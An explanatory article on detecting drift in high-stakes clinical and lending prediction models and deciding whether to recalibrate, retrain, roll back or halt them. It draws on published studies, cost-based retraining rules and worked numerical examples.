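# Retraining, rolling back or halting a high-stakes model after drift

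## Drift and the possible responses to it

Hospitals, lenders and other institutions use statistical and machine-learning models to estimate the probability that a patient will deteriorate overnight, a mammogram shows cancer or a borrower will default. Developers fit such a model to past records and someone reviews it, after which its parameters usually stay fixed while people rely on it. But the conditions behind those records keep changing, as when laboratories switch tests, lenders enter new markets or a pandemic empties surgical wards. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, in the outcomes it predicts or in the relation between them, and it may make the model perform worse.

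Once staff detect drift, they must decide whether to correct the model, retrain it, roll back to an earlier version or stop using it. The decision is hard mainly because evidence that something has changed seldom shows what has changed, and because a retrained model can behave in ways that nobody has reviewed.

### Kinds of drift

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert working group hosted by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. It classifies drift by which part of the data changes. Here, X stands for the inputs and y for the outcome.

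- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs alone, P(X), while the relation between inputs and outcome holds. A lender starts advertising to students, who default exactly as often as earlier applicants with the same income and debts.
- **Target drift** is a change in how common the outcome is, P(y). An outbreak doubles the number of pneumonia cases.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y|X). Interest rates jump, and borrowers with the same income and debts as before now default more often.

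Different kinds of drift often occur together. In the working group's example, COVID-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and also changed an infected person's risk of death.

The effect of drift on a model depends on whether it damages calibration or discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

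A model can lose its calibration and still rank patients correctly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model that moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. Suppose septic patients look the same in both places. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4 for the average patient, and every individual's odds rise by the same factor, 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% now has a true risk of about 49%. The ranking of patients hasn't changed, so the AUROC is the same, but every predicted risk is too low.

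Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect care. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on older images. But the team had used 2016 data to set the threshold for recalling a woman for further tests. In 2023, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the team raised the threshold without changing the model. This only partly corrected the problem, since the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, and the rate at the second service was still about twice the human rate.

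### A hospital example

In an invented example, a hospital runs a warning model on 10,000 admissions a year, and 500 of those patients deteriorate. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the model raises an alert. Specificity is the share of the other patients, here 9,500, for whom it raises no alert.

| | At launch | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 85% |
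| Deteriorating patients caught | 400 | 350 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 100 | 150 |
| False alarms | 950 | 1,425 |
| Alerts per patient caught | 3.4 | 5.1 |

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured the effect of drift on a sepsis model by comparing its performance on intensive care admissions from 2008–2010 and 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed about one more septic patient and raised about seven more false alarms in the later period.

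The rise in false alarms becomes visible sooner than the rise in missed patients. In an average month about 42 of the hospital's patients deteriorate, and the expected number caught falls from 33 to 29. Chance moves that count by two or three in either direction, so one month of data is weak evidence of a decline. False alarms rise from about 79 a month to 119, and chance moves that count by only eight or so. Staff will notice the extra false alarms within weeks, but the extra missed patients, who matter more, may take several months to show up in the statistics.

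### What can set off an alarm

The easiest cause of drift to fix is a broken data feed. For example, a hospital might update its record system and stop using a field that held a blood result, so the model receives blanks. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) point out in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that such faults can make a model seem to have decayed when it is still accurate. Retraining on the faulty records would build the fault into the new version.

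New equipment and new code systems are harder to handle because the data arrive intact but mean something different. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening model whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machines, although the model itself had not changed. A hospital's move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases can do similar damage to a model that relies on diagnosis codes. However, the apparent size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether it will cause a detectable shift. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a mortality model on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift at two hospitals that had upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage. They did find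 shifts at a hospital where the number of times two other blood tests were performed had changed, which reflects clinical practice more than equipment.

A model's performance sometimes drifts because the model is being applied to different people. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts flagged a median of 19 patients for every true case in its first year. From February 2021 the figure was 136. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, traced the increase to a decision to apply the model to a much broader population. Among patients like those it was first used on, the figure was still 22. A team that saw only the overall figure might well have retrained the model, even though its performance in its original use had barely changed.

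The model itself may also have changed. Rotalinti and colleagues count a manufacturer's change to the alert threshold as a cause of drift. The vendor of a hosted model can also replace it without any action by the user. Guan and colleagues mention a test in which GPT-4 was given the same radiology exam questions several months apart and answered differently 25.5% of the time, though some of the difference may be ordinary randomness in its answers.

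A model can be right to issue more alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the rise without any fault in the model. The study did not measure accuracy, so it shows a heavier burden on nurses but not whether the model was wrong.

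Some drift alarms are due to chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily monitoring with no drift. One of the detectors was the population stability index, common in credit scoring, which sorts people into bins and measures how far the share in each bin has moved from a reference sample. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 people a day, on about 12 days with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. Small batches produce more false alarms because, when nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of people in the batch. For ten bins and 50 people that is 0.18, just under the customary alarm level of 0.2. Another detector Singh tried, at its default settings, almost never raised a false alarm, but it almost never detected real drift either. These results come from one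 census dataset, so the batch sizes should not be treated as rules for other settings.

### Drift that performance figures miss

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested how much drift can be detected by monitoring a model's performance alone. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a classifier for 14 findings. It tracked the classifier's AUROC and also ran three tests that need no diagnoses. The first reduces each image to 512 numbers and compares a recent batch with an earlier one, the second compares the classifier's outputs, and the third combines the two.

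The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural experiment in drift. From March 2020, a once uncommon pattern of lung opacities became frequent, and fewer patients with other illnesses came in. Radiologists could plainly see both changes. The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave, but the combined test detected the drift after a delay.

The researchers then created artificial drift by adding extra patients of one kind to batches of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%, and the team could not explain the difference. An increase in male patients reached statistical significance at 40% in batches of 4,000 images but never in batches of 500, which a small clinic might take a long time to collect. When the team oversampled patients from one hospital site, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, but scores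 for individual findings were more sensitive.

Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring performance alone is a poor proxy for detecting data drift. Not all drift needs correcting, however, and a steady AUROC can mean that the model still ranks patients well despite it. But a steady AUROC can also mislead. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings used to compute the score, so the score could not show whether the model failed to recognise it. The diagnoses used for scoring came from software that extracts them from radiologists' reports, and that software can drift too. Kore and colleagues also describe a hospital that checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women. If its patients become mostly women, the check will still measure performance mostly on men. A change detected by input monitoring is therefore best treated as a reason to measure performance again.

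Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, argue that it is necessary to identify the cause of drift before correcting for it, because the wrong correction may do harm. If a disease has become more common, a light adjustment of the model's outputs is often enough. The same adjustment after a change of scanner can make calibration much worse, and the two causes can look alike in the outputs. Their method estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference images to match it, and compares them with the new images again. If the difference disappears, the change in prevalence explains it. If the images still differ, covariate shift is present. The method identifies the type of drift but not its specific cause. A new scanner and a younger population would both be classed as covariate shift, so someone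 would still have to ask the radiology department which it was.

Rotalinti and colleagues recommend similar manual steps: check whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in the population and in measurement, then review how staff define and label the outcome. They present the result as a list of likely causes, not as proof.

### The responses and what each leaves unreviewed

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks without relearning how it weighs its inputs. Retraining refits some or all of the model's parameters on newer data. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. A halt takes the model out of use, for some or all purposes, until someone decides to resume using it or retire it. The fallback is whatever does the work in the meantime, such as unaided staff, a simple score or an older system.

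| Response | What changes | What remains unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Only the intensity of monitoring | Harm to patients or applicants during the wait |
| Repair the data feed | Inputs return to their earlier form | Decisions that staff made on the faulty inputs |
| Recalibrate | The predicted risks | Whether the ranking still holds, especially in small groups |
| Retrain | Some or all parameters | The new model's behaviour, including on cases the old one got right |
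| Roll back | An earlier version returns | That version's performance on today's population and data feeds |
| Restrict use | The model runs only for some groups, sites or purposes | Whether the limit is in the right place, and how people outside it fare |
| Halt | The fallback takes over | The fallback's own error rate |

The working group bases the choice of response on the speed, size, cause and likely impact of the drift. A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system may warrant temporary suspension. Closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small drift in a screening tool. This guidance helps in extreme cases, but the hospital in the example, with 50 more missed patients a year and no known cause, falls somewhere in between.

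Retraining produces a model with new parameters that the original reviewers did not test. The new model is easy to mistake for the old one with fresher data, because the name, the inputs and often the design stay the same. The parameters work jointly, so a change that improves predictions for newly common patients can also change predictions for patients whose circumstances have not changed. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which an update erases something the model had learned, such as how to recognise a rare condition or a disease subtype.

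Suppose the hospital retrains its model and runs both versions on the test records from launch, which include 500 patients who deteriorated. Each version catches 400, so the reported sensitivity stays at 80%. But the two groups of 400 may have only 300 patients in common, so the new version could miss as many as 100 patients whom the old one caught (each of them a negative flip). The newer training data are also a problem, because staff have been acting on the old model's alerts and have altered some of the outcomes in those records.

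The case for using a model, the choice of inputs and the description of its intended use carry over from the original review, but the measured accuracy, the calibration and the results for particular groups do not. The alert threshold also needs a new review, because the same cut-off applied to new risk estimates may flag a different number of people. The nurses' experience of the old model is out of date as well. If they had learned that its alerts were usually wrong for patients just back from surgery, they will keep discounting those alerts until someone tells them that the model has changed or they see a patient deteriorate after such an alert.

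## The case for retraining promptly

Each week that the hospital in the example keeps its drifted model, it misses about one more deteriorating patient than at launch and raises about nine more false alarms. Supporters of prompt retraining argue that delay lets these errors accumulate. They add that the original approval now offers little protection, because the reviewers tested the model on a population that has since changed.

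Some failures also cannot be fixed by anything less than retraining. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, on eye scans. The model had been trained only on scans of healthy eyes, and in an eye with macular degeneration it mistook a blister under the retina for the choroid. Changing a threshold could not have fixed this error. After retraining on newly labelled scans of diseased eyes, the model produced an outline that almost matched one drawn by hand.

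### A rule for when to retrain

Harrison Katz, who leads a forecasting team at Airbnb, treats retraining as a bet. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, compares the cost of retraining with the cost of staying stale. Let C be the cost of retraining, including staff time, computing and the risk of faults in the new version. Let B be the loss from keeping a stale model until the next chance to replace it, and p the probability that the world has shifted. Retraining costs C either way. Keeping the model costs B if the world has shifted and nothing if it hasn't, so its expected cost is pB. Retraining is the cheaper choice when C < pB, or

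p > C/B.

In Katz's example, a retrain costs about $1,000 and stale forecasts lose $500 a day. If the model is certainly stale, retraining pays for itself after two days. If there is only a 20% chance that it is stale, the expected loss is $100 a day and retraining pays for itself after ten days.

A follow-up paper, *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026), sets the threshold at C/(C + B) instead, where B is only the loss from waiting in excess of the cost of retraining. If B is the total loss from waiting, that excess is B − C, and the threshold becomes C/B, the same as in the first formula.

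For the hospital, suppose each extra missed patient costs $20,000, the next planned update is six months away, and retraining and testing cost $60,000. Six months of drift would mean 25 extra missed patients, so B is $500,000 and the threshold is 12%. The hospital should retrain even if it thinks the model is probably fine.

A single alarm can be enough to pass that threshold. Suppose harmful shifts begin in one month out of 20, and the hospital's detector raises an alarm in 80% of those months and in 10% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of a real shift is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If the hospital has just changed its laboratory supplier and sets the prior probability at 30% instead of 5%, the same alarm raises it to 77%. Katz recommends adjusting in this way around known disruptions and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods.

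### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule assumes that the new model is in use as soon as someone decides to train it. If labelling, testing and installation take two of the six months, retraining can prevent only four months of losses, or about $333,000, and the threshold rises to 18%.

The shift may also end on its own. If there is an even chance that it will end before the new model goes live, the expected saving halves again and the threshold rises to 36%, so the 30% alarm no longer meets it. The hospital would also risk installing a model fitted to conditions that no longer hold. Katz answers that the evidence fades when a shift reverses, so a brief disturbance never triggers a retrain. This works for a disturbance of two weeks but not for an epidemic wave that lasts three months. Staff also know least at the beginning of such a wave. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction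 algorithms to model drift*, which used more than 109,000 cases from a German university hospital, notes that nobody could foresee early in the COVID-19 pandemic how far the data would move, and developers could adjust their models only in retrospect.

C is the least reliable number. If the example with the 18% threshold also includes a one-in-50 chance that the new version contains a serious fault costing $5 million, C rises from $60,000 to $160,000 and the threshold rises to 48%. If the chance is one in ten, C is $560,000, which is more than retraining could save, so the hospital should not retrain even if it is certain that the model is stale. Nobody at the hospital is likely to know whether the chance is one in 50 or one in ten.

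Detecting a shift also doesn't establish that retraining would help. Katz suggests fitting a small extra model to recent data. If it clearly outperforms the deployed model, real-world conditions have changed. If both perform badly, the problem is probably in the inputs, labels or data feed.

### How much a stale model loses

The clearest measurement of B comes from Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 emergency visits from July 2018 to June 2024 to test a model that estimates at triage whether a child will need to be admitted. The team trained the model on the first year of visits, then replayed the next five years to compare nine retraining intervals with a version that was never retrained.

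The unchanged model became somewhat worse at ranking children by risk, with its AUROC falling from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its bed forecasts worsened far more. Each forecast adds up the predicted risks of all the children who arrive in a day to get the expected number of admissions, and the daily bed error is the gap between that sum and the actual number. The unchanged model's error grew from 2.7 beds to 10.6, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. With weekly retraining, the error in 2024 was 1.8 beds.

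| Retraining interval | Mean AUROC over five years | Mean daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| One year | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly, and the team recommends retraining at least monthly. They call monthly retraining non-inferior, but they only tested for a difference and found no significant one, which is weaker evidence than showing that any loss stays within a margin fixed beforehand. Performance also did not decline steadily as the interval grew. Retraining every three months did slightly worse than every six, and yearly did slightly worse than every two years. Western Australia's first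 large COVID-19 wave came in early 2022, so when the model was retrained relative to that wave may have mattered as much as how often.

The model retrained every three years ranked children as well as the one retrained weekly, but its bed error was more than twice as large. Less frequent retraining therefore mostly harmed calibration, which recalibration might have fixed with less work than retraining.

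The same research group found a similar pattern at a second hospital in the Perth area, which treats adults as well as children. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use on data from 2018 to 2023. The unchanged model had a mean bed error of 7.4, compared with 4.5 for quarterly retraining and 4.0 for half-yearly retraining. The difference between the two schedules could have been due to chance. Even with retraining, bed error rose over the six years, although the retrained models' AUROC improved. The team attributes the rise to retraining each time on all the data since 2016, which gave recent changes little weight.

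Other evidence suggests that models can lose performance slowly. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed four clinical models for two and a half years and found that they could stay effective for more than a year before gradually declining. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on 2018 admissions to Hong Kong's public hospitals after training each on a single earlier year. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data and 0.881 for the best, which was trained on 2013 data. The ten-year-old model was therefore less than 0.03 below the best. However, AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the decline in Perth was in calibration.

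### Which data to retrain on

Retraining on recent data alone lets a model adapt quickly, but it may leave too few cases to learn from. The Toronto study is the main evidence for the recent-data approach. Subasri and colleagues trained their mortality model on admissions from 2010 to 2018 to estimate, each day, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then replayed March 2019 to August 2020 day by day, a stretch that includes the first wave of COVID-19, and compared several ways of updating the model:

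- at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days
- when a test detected drift, using only the most recent 7 to 270 days of data
- when a test detected drift, using all the data to date

The test compared the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for a reference sample, so it could detect drift before deaths appeared in the records. Updating the model when the test detected drift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged. The best results came from updates 120 days apart, each using the previous 60 days of data. Longer training caused overfitting and made the model lose earlier patterns.

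The paper reports that drift-triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is implausibly large. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than chance at best. In the paper's other drift experiments, the largest reported loss for any diagnostic group is 0.26, and most are much smaller. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint, and the study is better evidence that updating helped than of how much it helped.

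Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about recent data. They used logistic regression to predict weeks of dangerously high blood sugar in 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. Without updates, the average AUROC was about 0.60. Retraining on all the data so far raised it to about 0.65, while retraining on the latest batch alone made almost no difference. Sample size probably explains much of the conflict. The Toronto hospitals take in some two thousand patients in sixty days, but a batch in the diabetes study held about 20 or 30.

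More data can also make a model worse if it comes from the wrong patients. When Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on growing amounts of data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse at academic ones. A hospital that retrains monthly therefore still has to choose which patients the new version learns from.

### Schedules and drift triggers

Retraining on a schedule is predictable but wastes retrains when nothing has changed. A trigger can avoid that waste if it fires at the right time. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, August 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs. One policy retrained at regular intervals, one retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and one retrained when the ADWIN detector found a statistically reliable change in the error rate. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. Each retrain also involved a delay, during which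 the old model kept making predictions and no further retrain could start.

With a model that stays fixed between retrains, the share of correct predictions after the drift began was as follows on artificial data:

| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| ADWIN | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never retrain | 49% | 50% | 53% |

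The schedule clearly outperformed both triggers except when conditions kept switching back and forth, where the triggers' small lead could be chance. The error threshold used about 70% of its retrains on noise before any drift began. ADWIN barely detected gradual drift and left most of its retrains unused.

A team could easily overlook some effects of delay. With a budget of 20 retrains, the schedule retrained every 500 predictions, but at the longest standard delay a new model took 520 predictions to go live, so every second retrain was blocked and only about ten were left. The same delay improved the error-threshold policy after sudden drift, from 49% correct to 72%, because it stopped the policy from using up its retrains early.

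Dasari also ran the policies on real loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. The model got 70% of predictions right under the schedule, 69% under ADWIN, 67% under the error threshold and 49% when left unchanged. These figures are weak evidence about real lending. Dasari added artificial drift to the loan data, so the fall to 49% does not measure what happened to borrowers. The simulation also provides each loan's outcome immediately after the prediction, while a real lender may wait a year or more to find out whether a loan defaults.

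When the model instead learned a little from every case, no retraining policy beat never retraining by a meaningful margin. That result comes from a simple linear model with outcomes that were known immediately. Learning from every case is also hard to use in medicine or lending, because the model changes again before anyone can review it.

A dataset that Dasari rejected provides an even stronger case against retraining whenever drift is detected. In its 590,000 card transactions, 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted, but accuracy did not consistently decline. ADWIN, a drift detector, used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

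Katz's follow-up paper favours retraining on a trigger over retraining on a calendar schedule. It simulates a deployed model and a shadow copy that keeps learning from new data. The trigger retrains the deployed model when the two have diverged more than the passage of time alone would explain. It beat a well-tuned calendar schedule in all 72 settings with drift, and the combined cost of retraining and excess error was about a third lower on average. Without drift, the trigger retrained the model 1.4 times in 200 periods, compared with 47 for the calendar schedule.

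Much of the disagreement comes from differences in set-up. Dasari's policies have a hard cap on retrains, so a false alarm in spring can leave none for a real shift in autumn. In Katz's simulation, a false alarm only leads to one unnecessary retrain. Katz also tuned the trigger on simulated examples of the same kind of drift it would later face, which no hospital can do. Dasari's set-up is more realistic for an institution that can manage only a few reviewed updates a year. A schedule with room for an extra retrain after a confirmed shift looks like the sensible default. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar, with monthly retraining as the minimum, but neither they nor Dasari tested the combination.

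### Forecasting the gain from a new model

A drift detector can show that data have changed, but not how much better a new model would be. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, try to predict that improvement directly. They start with a handful of past models, each trained at a different date and scored on every later batch of data. They then fit a simple regression to estimate how the error rate depends on the training date, the scoring date, the time between them and the size of the shift in the data. They use it to forecast the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained, with a range of uncertainty for each.

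The method then estimates a range for the total cost of each option, retraining now or keeping the current model, including later retrains. It compares the two ranges at their 95th percentile, so it chooses the option whose bad outcomes are less costly. On most of the datasets, this cautious comparison did better than comparing the middle of the ranges.

The user must supply one number, α, the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. On Australian electricity prices, the method retrained 2.5 times on average when α was 0.1 and almost never when α was 0.9. ADWIN, which doesn't account for cost, retrained about once in both cases. The method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets.

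Regol and colleagues also show that, over T periods, if each newer batch of training data changes the error rate by at most L, the best plan retrains no more than T − √(α/L) times. With eight periods, an L of one percentage point and an α of 0.9, this limit is below zero, so the model should not be retrained. The limit is a useful check on any fixed schedule. However, none of the seven datasets comes from medicine or credit, and the forecasts assume that future models will improve on old ones in roughly the way past models did. A sudden change in clinical practice could make that assumption wrong.

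### Objections and the advocates' reply

None of the hospital studies had staff use a retrained model. In a replay, each new version goes live without a review. Staff also don't act on its alerts, so their actions can't change the records that the next version learns from.

The studies also measure average performance, which can hide negative flips. In the diabetes study, up to 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next, and the AUROC does not show how many of those changes were for the worse.

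C is the harder problem. Retraining the Perth model takes about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors, so computing costs almost nothing. According to Ong and colleagues, the real expenses are finding out what kind of drift has occurred, collecting and labelling representative data, and checking that the new version is safe and can still do what the old one could. None of the studies estimates the harm from a rare but severe new error, and the hospital example shows that this harm alone can reverse the decision.

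Advocates can reply that the same uncertainty applies to B, because a stale model also makes rare, severe errors that its average hides. In the diabetes study, the gap in AUROC between girls and boys was 0.11 without updates and 0.08 with full retraining, though the gaps for age and parental education did not shrink. Katz argues that rough written costs are better than unstated ones, and recommends doubling and halving each figure to see whether the decision changes. When Regol and colleagues tried something similar on one dataset, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the cost ratio was far off, and overestimating the cost of retraining did more harm than underestimating it. That result counts against excessive caution, but their costs did not include a small chance of disaster.

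A better reply is that the hospital can train a new version promptly without installing it promptly. It can run the candidate silently beside the old model, compare their predictions, and discard the candidate if it does worse. This removes much of the risk from C but lengthens the delay. It works well for common errors but is slow to reveal rare ones. If the new version makes a severe error in one patient out of 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. At 10,000 admissions a year, that takes more than three and a half months, and a hospital on a monthly schedule would have replaced the version three times by then. Testing on old records would be faster, but it would measure performance on the hospital's past patients.

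## The case for the smallest correction that works

Retraining takes so long to test because it can move any prediction in either direction. Many clinical prediction researchers therefore prefer the simplest update that repairs the observed fault. Their main argument is that every number estimated from new data carries some noise, and a hospital that has just detected drift has far fewer recent patients than the original developers had. Refitting the whole model on those patients also discards what the older data showed about how strongly each input predicts the outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* adds that medical data arrive slowly, so simple updates are often highly effective, though complex ones may become useful as data accumulate.

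Small corrections are also easier to review. If the only change is one number added to every score, a reviewer can calculate its effect on any patient before the new version goes live.

### A ladder of updates

Statisticians usually write these updates in log-odds. A predicted risk p has log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a risk of 50% has log-odds of 0 and lower risks have negative values. Adding a constant to z multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Logistic regression produces z directly, as an intercept plus a sum of the inputs weighted by coefficients. For other models, the formula converts the predicted risk to z.

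The ladder below combines the updates described in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) and *Updating risk prediction models*, a university lecture by the biostatistician Jean Feng. The letters a, b, c and β stand for numbers estimated from recent patients' data, and x is the value of an input.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Can it reorder patients? |
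|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | a + z | 1 | No |
| Intercept and slope | a + bz | 2 | No, if b is positive |
| Some coefficients | a + bz + Σcx, summed over the chosen inputs | 2, plus 1 per chosen input | Yes |
| Full refit | a + Σβx, summed over all inputs | 1, plus 1 per input | Yes |

Adjusting the intercept or slope is recalibration, and re-estimating coefficients is retraining. Adjusting the intercept corrects predicted risks that are too high or too low on average. Adjusting the slope corrects risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough. With a slope of 0.8 and the intercept unchanged, a predicted risk of 12% rises to 17% and one of 88% falls to 83%. Re-estimating some coefficients suits a change that affects only a few inputs, such as a new blood test that gives higher results than the old one.

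The first three updates need only the old model's output and the patient's data, so a hospital can apply them to a vendor's model whose internals it cannot access. Feng also describes intermediate steps for particular kinds of model. Developers can retrain only the last layers of a neural network, or keep the branches of a decision tree and re-estimate the risk at the end of each one.

### An intercept correction in numbers

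Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three risk groups and predicts 72 deteriorations in total, but 124 patients deteriorate. The correction adds the same constant, a, to every patient's predicted log-odds so that the average predicted risk matches the observed rate. Here a is about 0.69, which doubles each patient's predicted odds of deteriorating.

| Patients | Old risk | Corrected risk | Expected cases before | Expected cases after |
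|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 3.9% | 12 | 23.5 |
| 300 | 10% | 18.2% | 30 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 30% | 46.2% | 30 | 46.2 |

The correction raises every patient's predicted risk but doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. The effect on alerts depends on how the hospital uses the model. If nurses respond to the 10% of patients with the highest risk, they will see the same 100 people. If the model raises an alert at any risk above 15%, the number of alerts goes from 100 to 400. The hospital should therefore review the threshold after even the smallest correction.

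Vergouwe and colleagues describe a logistic regression model developed on 409 men with prostate cancer to predict whether a tumour was indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. In that group 20% of tumours were indolent, but among 278 men whose cancer was found by screening in Rotterdam, 49% were. The model's predicted probabilities were far too low for the screened men and needed an intercept correction of 2.58, which multiplies the odds by about 13. The slope was already close to the ideal of 1, at 1.01, and the AUROC was 0.75 before and after the correction.

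A full refit on the 278 men did no better at ranking and made the predictions too extreme. After the team allowed for overfitting, the refitted model had a calibration slope of 0.86, where 1 is ideal. Refitting on only the first 100 men gave a slope of 0.76.

### Choosing the simplest adequate update

Vergouwe and colleagues choose an update by testing whether a full refit fits the recent data significantly better than each simpler option. They compare the refit with the unchanged model, then the intercept correction, then the intercept-and-slope correction, and choose the first option that the refit doesn't significantly improve on. For the prostate model, the refit was significantly better than the unchanged model (p < 0.001) but not significantly better than the intercept correction (p = 0.40), so they corrected the intercept.

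That test was designed for logistic regression. Sharon Davis, a biomedical informatics researcher at Vanderbilt University, developed a procedure that also works for other kinds of model with a yes-or-no outcome. Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, objects to fixed updating plans because models respond differently to the same change in a hospital. As Feng explains it, the procedure has four steps:

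1. Build every candidate update from recent patients whose outcomes are known.
2. Measure each candidate's prediction error and compare it with that of a newly fitted model, which serves as the ideal.
3. Reject any candidate that is significantly worse than the new model.
4. Choose the simplest of those that remain.

In Feng's illustration, comparing each correction with a new model gives p = 0.001 for correcting the intercept alone, 0.06 for correcting the intercept and slope, and 0.1 for re-estimating some coefficients. At the usual 5% level, the procedure rejects the intercept-only correction and chooses the intercept and slope correction.

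A p-value of 0.06 means the data cannot clearly separate the second option from a new model, but the new model may still be better. With few patients, almost no option is significantly worse than the new model, so the hospital defaults to the simplest one. This protects the hospital from fitting noise, but it can also leave a real fault in place until more data arrive.

Large samples cause the opposite problem, because a test can then favour a full refit that improves predictions only slightly. Vergouwe and colleagues also tested a model of serious bacterial infection on 2,019 feverish children, and their procedure selected a full refit. This raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77, a gain that might not justify reviewing a new model. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports a similar result for a model that predicts the outcome of early pregnancies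 of unknown location. The test favoured refitting in both datasets, but an intercept-and-slope correction had already reduced the squared prediction error from 0.172 to 0.158 in one and from 0.286 to 0.267 in the other. Refitting reduced it only to 0.157 and 0.266. A hospital should therefore decide beforehand how large a gain would justify a more complex update.

### The kidney-injury model

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger surveillance system that includes Davis's procedure. The system updates its estimate of the model's calibration with each new outcome. The drift detector, ADWIN, raises an alarm only when calibration gets worse, and it also returns the stretch of recent data that reflects current conditions. Davis's procedure then uses those data to select an update or leave the model unchanged.

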